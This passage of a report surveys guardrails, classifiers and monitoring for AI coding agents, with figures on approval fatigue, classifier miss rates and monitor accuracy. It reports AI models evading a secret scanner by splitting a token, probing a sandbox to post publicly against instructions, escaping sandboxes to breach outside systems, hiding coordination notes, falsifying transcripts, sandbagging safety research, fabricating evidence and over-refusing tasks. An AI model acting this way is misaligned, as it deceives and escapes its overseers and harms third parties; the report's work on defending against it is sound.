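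Many users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

To test people's attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

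The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and developers may be more careful with their own databases. But the low stakes don't easily explain why attention fell during a session, since they stayed the same throughout. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, is a more likely explanation. It also means that every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. Each "ASK" in the deletion hook above adds to this fatigue.

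### What a classifier approves

Anthropic responded by replacing most permission prompts with a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this permission mode in March, and by mid-November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode lets the agent read and search without a check. It also permits edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands that the user's own narrow rules don't cover, go to a classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. This keeps the agent's arguments, and any malicious instructions in files it has read, from swaying the classifier toward approval.

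The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

Anthropic measured both kinds of error when it built the system:

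| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent is the most relevant of these figures for ordinary failures, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

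A false-block rate of 0.4 percent is low for a single call, but at SWE-chat's average of 59 calls per session, it would affect about a fifth of sessions if the errors were independent. The real figure may be lower, since Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, sees a block, correct or not, in about 10 percent of its sessions. Most false blocks only force a retry, because the agent can carry on by another route.

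Ray's theory helps explain the pattern in the table. For any fixed information about an action, there is a lowest possible false-block rate for each miss rate:

$$B^{*}(\beta) = \min\,\{\text{false-block rate} : \text{miss rate} \le \beta\}$$

No combination of checks that use the same information can beat this theoretical limit; that would take better information. Anthropic's second stage reads the same conversation as the first, and it reduced false blocks but increased misses. The figures don't show how close the classifier came to the limit.

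Anthropic later gave the classifier the repository's current Git status before commands that might discard uncommitted work. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) extends this idea to cloud systems, checking each request against the system's actual state. A command to shut down a server can be valid, for example, but the check can show that the server runs a critical database. In the paper's benchmark, fixed policies blocked 93 percent of the unsafe requests, and a consistency check caught the rest. Extra information can also make a classifier less accurate, however. Anthropic's classifier got worse at catching overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tools' output.

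Misses add up over a long run. If a share $q$ of calls is dangerous, the classifier misses a share $\beta$ of those, and a run has $H$ independent calls, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one dangerous call gets through}) = 1-(1-q\beta)^H$$

If one call in a hundred is dangerous and the classifier misses 17 percent of dangerous calls, it has about a 16 percent chance of letting at least one through in a run of 100 calls.

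Even so, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did. It stopped 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may flag the two kinds of session for different reasons. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

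Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested the same models with and without automatic review by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. It used 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03 percent of attempts with full access in Codex, and in 5.83 percent with Codex's automatic reviewer. Three recent Claude models rarely carried out the attack even without auto mode, averaging 0.09 percent, and never did with it.

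### Blocking changes what the agent does next

A test on recorded tool calls can't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray therefore reran a small agent on AgentDojo, with two models as its gate. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office-style tasks in which some of the material contains malicious instructions.

| | No gate | Stricter gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
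| Successful attacks | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four in five calls. The lighter gate barely affected the agent's work, but its effect on attacks wasn't statistically significant.

Ray then compared 389 tasks one by one. With the lighter gate, 29 attacks that had succeeded without it failed, but 22 others succeeded only with it. For the stricter gate, the numbers were 34 and 5. Some of these reversals may be chance differences between runs, but they show why counting only blocked attacks can overstate a gate's benefit, since an agent that can't take one route may choose a worse one.

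Tuning a judge to miss very few violations can also make it block many legitimate requests. Ray tuned one judge, Gemma-2-9B, so strictly that it missed about 1 percent of violations, but it blocked 78 percent of legitimate requests. At the strictest target, the tuning procedure made all 23 judges block everything. The test had only 35 violations to tune with, and more examples might allow a less strict setting. The judges also saw only short descriptions of what the user or attacker wanted, not complete tool calls.

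### Sandboxes and limited credentials

A sandbox can restrict a script that bypasses a deletion hook, because the sandbox's limits also apply to any program the agent starts. NVIDIA's security guidance, which Uchibeke cites, recommends fully virtualised environments for this reason.

However, a sandbox doesn't check whether an action it permits serves the task. If an agent has to update a customer database, the sandbox must let it connect, and the agent may then delete the wrong records over the same connection. A narrower credential, such as one that permits updates but not deletions, can help, but the token in the PocketOS case had no such limit.

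Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host machine break the isolation.

Mistakes in that configuration are easy to make and hard to notice. Yan compiled a reference table of Claude Code's built-in controls from the official documentation and later found three errors in it. The table described a setting that gives the agent access to extra directories as one that restricts access. It left out a feature that hides chosen credentials from commands in the sandbox. It was also imprecise about a list of permitted web addresses, which blocks nothing unless the developer turns on a stricter setting. None of the errors affected Yan's results, but a developer who made the last one would wrongly believe that the list blocked all other addresses. A team can check its configuration by having the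 agent attempt something harmless that the sandbox should block.

### Checks on finished work

A gate can also reject work the agent has already produced. For example, SWE-agent's editor in 2024 rejected edits that introduced syntax errors. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18 percent of SWE-bench Lite tasks with this check and 15 percent without it. Current models make fewer such errors, so the benefit is probably smaller today.

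*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) automatically converts a project's written rules into checks. A language model first rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests. Another model writes a program to enforce the rule. Rules about commands become checks that run before the command, and rules about style or structure become checks on the code. If a rule requires judgement, a model reviews the change but can only issue a warning.

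Sharma compared three versions of an agent running GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. All of them had the written rules.

| | Written rules only | Feedback from a reviewing model | Feedback from ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no detected violation | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Tasks solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Median time per task | 185 seconds | 379 seconds | 240 seconds |

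ContextCov graded its agent with the same checks that gave the agent feedback. The rise from 67.0 to 88.3 percent is good evidence that agents fix violations when a check reports them, but weaker evidence that they follow the rules as a developer would understand them. When people examined a sample of the violations the checks had found in existing code, 83 percent were genuine.

The improvement in solved tasks doesn't have this problem, because the benchmark's own tests measured it. With ContextCov, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the written rules alone, and it failed 9 that it had solved under those rules. But ContextCov also gave the agent up to five rounds of corrections, which it didn't get with the written rules alone. The agent got the same number of rounds with the reviewing model without any benefit, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gain.

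Sharma deliberately has ContextCov interpret ambiguous rules strictly. It treats "Use pnpm" (a package installer) as a ban on three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that false blocks like this push developers to write clearer rules. That may be true, but someone has to notice the block and correct the rule, which is difficult if the agent is working overnight.

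*ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches the relevant rules to each step of an agent's plan. The agent can't mark a step as complete until it has submitted evidence that it followed the strict rules. For some rules, it must also run a test.

In nine programming tasks, agents followed 51 percent of the rules when the rules were only in a file, 68 percent when ZORO also added them to the plan, and 80 percent when it required evidence as well. Compliance rose most for rules about how to work, such as asking before choosing a colour or running a migration after changing a database, from 35 percent without ZORO to 87 percent with it. It rose less for rules about the code itself, from 59 to 75 percent, perhaps because agents can pick up many of those from the existing code.

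Each task had only one run per condition. ZORO's gate checks only that the agent has submitted evidence, not that the evidence is true. Zhao and colleagues found that agents sometimes fabricate this evidence. Ma and colleagues attribute many of the remaining violations to ambiguous rules that agents followed literally. In a separate study with 12 developers, 13 rules failed in the first task. The developers rewrote them, and 12 worked in the next task.

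The checks usually run quickly. AgentSpec evaluates a rule for code in about 3 milliseconds, and the Open Agent Passport takes a median of 53 milliseconds per call, or roughly 3 seconds over a session of 59 calls. Most of the added time and token use comes from what the agent does in response. ContextCov's corrections added almost a minute to the median task, and ZORO used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding.

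### Six weeks of fixes

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but a team has to work with its guardrails for as long as the project runs, while the code and the models change. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* follows one set of rules and checks through six weeks of daily use. The author's repository held notes and small scripts for job applications, language study and paperwork. Three agent tools worked on it under the same rules.

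The author recorded 118 failures. The largest group, 48, was stale documentation: statements that had become false as other files changed. In another 20, an agent stated something false, and only 6 were destructive or risky actions. The author added code, such as a hook or a commit check, in response to 38 failures, added a written rule in response to 23, and only corrected the affected file for the other 57. The same kind of failure recurred in 39 cases and did not recur for at least a week in 8. The outcome of the other 71 is unknown, often because the study ended too soon.

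To test which of five fixes still mattered, the author restored the repository to its state before each one and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times with the fix and three times without it.

| Original failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding a file of instructions | Commit gate | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
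| Quoting a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a cover letter | Commit gate | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping uncommitted notes with a Git command | Hook | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the commit gate for outdated totals made a visible difference. It rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the incorrect lines, which the agent then corrected. The agent declined to start in another run with this gate and in all six runs of the last task. It was following a written rule to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close, and the deadlines in the old copy of the repository looked imminent. This resembles the over-refusal that AgentGuard's rules caused.

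Older models sometimes still needed the fixes. Two earlier versions of Sonnet used the forbidden dash in 2 of 12 letters, and the gate caught the only one of those two that it checked. Sonnet 4.5 overestimated time in two of three runs with the written rule about time estimates and in two of three without it.

Three runs are too few to show that a failure has gone away. A mistake that an agent makes in one run out of ten has a 73 percent chance of not appearing in three runs. The agent never tried the destructive Git command in any of the six runs, so the replay didn't test the hook. A team could reasonably drop a written rule about time estimates after a few clean replays. It should require much more evidence before removing a hook that protects unsaved work, because an idle hook adds little overhead and a single failure could do a lot of damage.

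The hooks and other fixes also caused new problems. The hook for dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same error recurred weeks later. The hook also missed some valid forms of a command it was meant to block. The author had added a program that synchronised files in the background to keep agents from editing outdated copies. It sometimes created conflicts while agents were working, so the author had to add another check to pause it.

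In 74 recorded sessions, the hook blocked 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders, and all four attempts to overwrite shared history. The counts don't separate correct blocks from false ones. To measure its false-block rate, a team has to save the blocked commands and have someone review them.

Documentation was the hardest thing to keep up to date. Each new commit check stopped one kind of stale statement, but within nine days a different kind appeared. The author also had a language model audit the whole repository every month. In a test with 47 known stale statements, a single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them on average, and three audits together found 64 percent. In every audit, at least 93 percent of the findings were correct.

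The same model found 80 percent of 20 errors that the author had planted. Planted errors were evidently easier to spot than real ones, so a team that tests its checks only with invented mistakes may overestimate how well they work. The result for real statements is probably too high as well, because 22 of the 47 came from an earlier audit by a language model.

The rules grew from about 4,900 words to 17,400 in 18 days. The author cut them by a third, but they had grown by another 27 percent by the time the study ended. The paper recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and replaying the original failure after a model upgrade. The 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so a team could afford to run many more than three before removing a rule.

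## What does monitoring after the action catch, and can the damage be undone?

When a hook misses a dangerous command, the command runs, and the team finds out only if someone examines what the agent did. Monitoring after the fact can also find failures that no rule covered.

### From the log to a response

Monitoring starts with the trajectory and any other records the harness keeps. The database, the cloud provider and the Git host usually keep their own logs of the requests they receive, which helps if the agent can edit the harness's log.

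A program, a model or a person then reviews the record. Few teams can read everything, so an automated reviewer usually goes first and raises an alert when something looks bad enough. The alert may pause the agent, page an engineer or join a queue for the next morning. The total delay is

$$T_{\text{response}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{stop}}$$

and monitoring can prevent only the harm that would have come after it. With the oversized cloud database described earlier, an alert a month late would still have saved most of the money. The PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds.

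Some monitors can halt a live run, while others review it when it has ended.

| Form of monitoring | When the review happens | What it can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Check between steps | During the run | The agent's next actions |
| Check before the final reply | After the last tool call | What the agent tells the user |
| Review of a finished run | Minutes to weeks later | Repairs, credentials and whether the work ships |
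| Analysis of many runs | Weeks or months later | Future runs |

A monitor that checks an agent's work between steps can also be an enforced guardrail. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents while they work, describes LivePlan, a system that sorts an agent's actions into workflow phases and looks for loops and skipped phases. If it finds a severe case, it blocks the proposed action and has a model write advice for the agent.

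Another system, Wink, inspects the run at fixed intervals. *Cadence* objects that a healthy run then gets as much supervision as one in trouble. Fixed intervals also delay detection. If a monitor checks every ten steps, a bad action goes undetected for at least four or five steps on average, but Zhao and colleagues found that the median window for fixing a decisive error was one step.

### Why OpenAI began to monitor whole runs

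OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together while the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

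Each step could pass a check on single actions. But the model had written, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was taking these steps to get past the scanner, so anyone reading the whole run would have seen the problem.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

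OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. It published no counts, so we can't calculate what share of the bad actions they caught. The model also didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replay.

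One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, but it timed out and never ran. The low severity rating seems to be based on the outcome rather than the action. If a monitor misses the same command again, the command may run.

OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because if the monitor missed a circumvention, everyone else could easily have missed it too.

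### Layers, coverage and the time to stop

By October 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal agents in several layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals instead of its text. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that such probes can detect reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) in real time.

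Even an accurate monitor misses whatever it isn't connected to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

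According to OpenAI's report on the breach, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor the company has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, about an incident it had studied closely, so it is much weaker evidence than a test on new incidents. The claim is plausible, though, and a day is plenty of time to stop an agent.

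The investigators, who came from the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also had to deal with falsified evidence. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. The obvious precaution is to store the logs where the agent can't write and compare them with the records of outside services.

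*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a separate three-week test that found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has also worked on the last part of the delay. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem and give the order. Stopping the model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a script that the agent has already started. In one account of the reported Windows deletion, a script removed the files in 103 seconds, so halting the model halfway through might not have saved any files.

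### Poor work that looks honest

A monitor can cover every run and still miss a failure that leaves no clear trace. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the task was described as safety research and about 16 percent when it was described as capabilities research.

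Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. In a single trajectory, that can look much like an agent struggling with a hard problem. Researchers saw the six-point gap only when they compared many runs with different task descriptions. According to the model's system card, also from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

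### How accurate are the monitors?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Researchers have tested some monitors that read whole trajectories, but mostly on artificial data.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small model to detect whether a run contains an anomaly and locate the step where it begins. To get enough examples, they took good runs from five fields, including programming, and inserted a fault into each, usually somewhere in the middle. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had continued from the fault. This produced more than 60,000 runs, half of them normal, with the location of every fault known.

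The trained model reached 82.9 percent precision and 82.5 percent recall. It named the correct step and described the fault at least roughly in 53.8 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for untrained models of similar size. But a third of the anomalies were inefficiencies, such as repeating a harmless action, so the recall figure doesn't measure how often the monitor would catch a destructive command. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how long a check takes.

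*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is closer to what a team would need because it checks whether an agent did something unsafe at any point in a run. The ATBench benchmark contains 1,000 runs by agents using many kinds of tools, and about half are unsafe. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
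|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5, standard 4B version | 69.2% | 80.3% | about 35% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, unified 4B version | 79.8% | 75.7% | about 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.5% | 87.1% | about 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.1% | 73.8% | about 23% |

Older safety filters did far worse, with Llama Guard 3 catching only 3.8 percent of the unsafe runs. These figures depend heavily on the test, since the standard version of AgentDoG 1.5 had precision and recall above 90 percent on R-Judge, an easier benchmark.

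The coding benchmark had 500 Codex-style runs, half of them unsafe, with dangers such as malicious instructions in a repository, compromised dependencies and destructive changes to files. The standard version of the monitor classified 80.0 percent of the runs correctly and the unified version 84.4 percent, where guessing would get 50 percent. The paper reports only accuracy for this benchmark, so the errors could be mostly misses or mostly false alarms. The monitor's training data also came from a generator much like the one behind ATBench, so the monitor may do less well on runs from real projects.

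A monitor's design can also cause it to miss bad steps. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes an early version of its detector that averaged numerical summaries of all the steps in a run. One bad step among many ordinary ones hardly changed the average, and the detector performed poorly. This is a particular risk for coding agents because a run may contain a hundred harmless calls and one deletion.

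### What a check before the reply can stop

AgentDoG 1.5 was also tested on live runs of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The check ran just before the agent's final reply, after all its tool calls. The paper argues that checking after every call would make long runs too slow.

Their timings support this. AgentDoG 1.5 begins its answer in a fraction of a second, but the 4B version writes about 380 to 490 tokens of analysis and judgement per check. At the reported speeds, a complete answer takes roughly 8 to 10 seconds. That would add at least eight minutes to a session with 59 tool calls, and one check would take about as long as the PocketOS deletion.

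With the 4B version of the monitor in place, unsafe replies fell from 9 of 16 cases to 3 on one benchmark, from 109 of 260 to 70 on another, and from 33 of 35 to 15 on a third. The results don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary tasks, so we don't know how many good replies the monitor would have withheld.

These numbers also apply only to harm done by the reply itself, such as revealing private information. The researchers excluded many of the third benchmark's attacks because the agent had already caused the damage through an earlier action. *AgentDoG 1.5* acknowledges this limit and recommends also checking tool calls selectively, restricting permissions and requiring human approval for high-risk actions.

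### Eight real alerts out of 108

All these tests used collections in which about half the runs were bad, a far larger share than in everyday work.

Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. A monitor with 80 percent recall catches 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 actions, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only 8 of 108 alerts, about 7 percent, are real. At 59 calls per session, 10,000 actions come from about 170 sessions, so the monitor raises nearly two alerts for every three sessions.

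| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 8 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 8 | 89% |

The top row roughly shows the results if the better version of AgentDoG 1.5 judged single actions instead of whole runs and made errors at the same rate as on ATBench. A team could tune the monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it would miss more harmful actions.

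At ten minutes per alert, reviewing all 108 would take 18 hours, or more than two hours of review for each real one. People who keep opening false alarms may also stop reading alerts carefully, as they do with permission prompts.

Adding a second review stage can reduce the number of alerts a person has to check. Suppose a more thorough reviewer checks the 108 alerts, confirms 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the false ones. About 7 real alerts and 5 false ones then reach a person. However, the two stages together catch 72 percent of the harmful actions, compared with 80 percent for the first stage alone. The second stage would also help less if both reviewers tend to misjudge the same actions, which is likely if they are similar models reading the same text.

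The false alarms matter less if the response causes little disruption. A monitor that is wrong in 100 of 108 alarms can still be practical if each alarm only triggers a quick copy of a folder, but not if each one pauses an overnight run until morning.

### Acting first and repairing later

A team may not need to prevent an action it can easily reverse. GoEX, a 2024 proposal from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, lets an action run and asks the user about it afterwards, because people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed command or a piece of generated code. It relies on undo, which reverses an action the user rejects, and on damage confinement, which limits what an action can affect in case undo isn't possible.

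People handle permission prompts poorly, and hard-to-reverse damage was rare in Tang and colleagues' chat logs. Both findings favour this approach. But GoEX is a design, and it doesn't show that people examine results more carefully than commands. A developer who approves prompts without reading them may well approve a list of changes the same way.

Undo can work in several ways, each with its own gaps.

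| Method | How it works | What it may not restore |
|---|---|---|
| Version control | Keeps every committed version of the project | Uncommitted work and anything outside the repository |
| Checkpoint | Copies the current state before an action | Whatever the copy left out |
| Transactional sandbox | Holds changes in a separate copy until someone accepts them | Messages and requests that left the sandbox |
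| Compensating action | Counters the first action with another, such as a refund | Anything that happened in between |

A checkpoint that records only changes made with the agent's editing tool won't restore a file that a shell command overwrote. A team can find gaps like this by having an agent damage a test project in several ways and then trying to restore it.

Damage is harder to undo when it is detected late. Suppose a shop backs up its database at midnight and an agent corrupts the prices at 2 p.m. If the shop restores the backup, it loses 14 hours of orders. If the database also logs every change, the shop can return to the moment before the error. But if nobody notices until 6 p.m., the shop has to separate four hours of genuine orders from the bad prices, and it may already have charged customers the wrong amount.

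A transactional sandbox avoids much of this because it keeps changes separate from the real project until someone accepts them. But if a developer has edited the same files in the meantime, someone has to reconcile the two versions. The agent also eventually has to leave the sandbox to finish any task that requires changing a live service.

### Going back to the right step

Liu and colleagues propose automatic repair, in which the monitor halts the run, restores the state from just before the faulty step and lets the agent try again. This would preserve the good work done before the error. But they didn't test it on a working agent, and their monitor identified the faulty step only a little more than half the time. The error stays in place if the monitor picks too late a step, and the agent loses sound work if it picks one too early.

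The method also needs an environment that the harness can restore. Shen and colleagues restored theirs in the replays described earlier, but those were benchmark tasks in an environment the researchers controlled. OpenAI cautions that its replays reconstructed the original environments imperfectly. An agent's surroundings may include a colleague's server, a shared queue and a third-party service, and a harness can't restore all of those to an earlier state.

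Restoring the earlier state, even perfectly, only gives the agent another attempt. The agent may make the same choice again unless the harness gives it feedback on what went wrong.

### Effects that nobody can take back

Some effects remain after a team has restored every file. OpenAI's long-running model found a better way to adjust the learning rate during an evaluation on a public contest to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request, a public proposal to change the code on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and opened the pull request.

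OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, another company's model, which had read the proposal and built on it. The pull request contained a useful training technique. If it had contained customer records or a password, closing it would not have erased the copies other people already had.

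Replacing a leaked credential stops further use of it but doesn't recover data that someone has already taken. Correcting a mistaken email doesn't make the recipient forget what it said. Refunding a customer doesn't undo a missed rent payment, and restoring a service doesn't give its users back the afternoon of work they lost. Deleted data can also be lost permanently if the backups were deleted too.

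Whether an action is reversible partly depends on how someone designed the service. After the PocketOS incident, Railway introduced a delay before deletions take effect. During such a delay, monitoring can prevent the loss entirely, provided that

$$T_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{delay}}$$

If a service keeps deleted data for two days, an alert that someone reads the next morning still leaves time to restore it. If the service kept the data for only a minute, the response would have to be automatic. The agent must not have permission to shorten this period or empty the trash, because it could then delete the data permanently right away.

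### Failures that nobody wrote a rule for

Monitoring can reveal failures that nobody had thought to write a guardrail against. OpenAI found the behaviour of its long-running model only through monitored use, because its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured it. It then built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI reports that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use, but it gives no figures.

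*ParanoiaEval* (2026) shows how to search for such failures on a larger scale. It concerns over-defensive work, in which an agent takes precautions that the evidence doesn't justify, such as adding a fallback for an error that can't occur. A permission check wouldn't normally block this, and developers are unlikely to report it as an incident.

The researchers started with 18,922 sessions from ordinary software development and split them into segments by task. Several models checked each segment for a defensive action, the risk behind it and enough context to judge whether it was excessive. The researchers kept a segment if even one model flagged it, which left 6,078 candidates. They eventually derived 44 recurring situations from the logs for a benchmark. The 6,078 segments don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers accepted many false alarms to avoid missing real cases.

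Users' reactions can also reveal failures. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes using reasoning models to search conversations for signs that the assistant didn't help, even if the user hasn't noticed a problem. Tang and colleagues relied on open complaints, so this method might find some of the failures they had to leave out. It is of little use for an agent that works overnight, because there is no user to react.

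Teams can also use logs to judge whether a proposed guardrail would work. Suppose a team learns from its logs that an agent split a token to get past a scanner. The team could write a rule that looks for split tokens, but the agent might then encode the token instead. Taking the token away from the agent, or limiting the addresses the token works with, would guard against both methods.

Before enforcing the new limit, the team can run it against a month of saved tool calls. If it would have blocked 40 calls, 38 of them legitimate, it is too strict. As with Ray's gates, only live runs can show how the agent reacts to a block, so the team could turn the limit on for a few projects first and read those runs closely.

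## Do guardrails prevent failures better than monitoring does?

Answering this question would require running the same agents on comparable projects, some with a new limit and others without it but with someone reviewing the agents' actions afterwards. A team that only tries the limit on a few projects and reads the resulting runs has half of that comparison. No published trial of coding agents appears to make the full comparison, so the case for either control rests on partial trials, studies of failed runs and some arithmetic.

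### What a fair trial would need

An experiment comparing guardrails with monitoring should use the same model, harness and tasks in both arms and assign runs to them at random. In the guardrail arm, a check can stop an action before it takes effect. In the monitoring arm, every action runs, and a reviewer then examines it and can respond, for instance by undoing it. A third arm with neither control would show how much harm occurs without them, and a fourth with both would show whether the second control adds anything to the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends crossing controls in this way for that last reason.

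The same model should do the checking in both arms of the trial. Otherwise, a difference in results might only mean that one reviewer was better than the other. The later reviewer will still have more information, because it can see what the action did. The trial should preserve this difference because it is an advantage of monitoring.

Most of the tasks should be ordinary work, since a test made up of traps can't show how often a guardrail gets in the way. The researchers would then count four outcomes in every arm:

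| Outcome | What to count |
|---|---|
| Harm | Damage that remains after all repairs, weighted by severity |
| Completed work | Tasks finished without harm, out of all tasks attempted |
| Delay | Time spent on checks, approvals, retries and repairs |
| Human effort | Minutes spent approving actions, reading alerts and fixing damage |

Comparing guardrails and monitors by how many actions they block or detect, rather than by how much harm occurs, would overstate the benefits of both. An agent may do the same damage another way after a guardrail blocks it, and a monitor may detect damage that can't be undone.

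### The closest trials

For coding agents, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. The researchers compared their own approval system, Caper, with six existing ones, using the same agent model throughout. The tasks included 682 from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary development request can lead to a leak, a deletion or a weakened security control. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file, and gave each a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

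An approver that reads only the command can't reliably tell whether it is safe, because the same command can have different effects in different projects. For example, `make clean && make` may delete old build files in one project and source code in another, depending on the Makefile. Caper therefore takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command and records what it does. It holds back the output while a separate model reviews a short report of changed files, secrets read and attempted network connections. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

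| | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Six existing systems | 14.8–21.2% | 35.3–94.1% |

Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of the safe twins. When the approver received predicted effects instead of observed ones, harm fell but false blocks did not.

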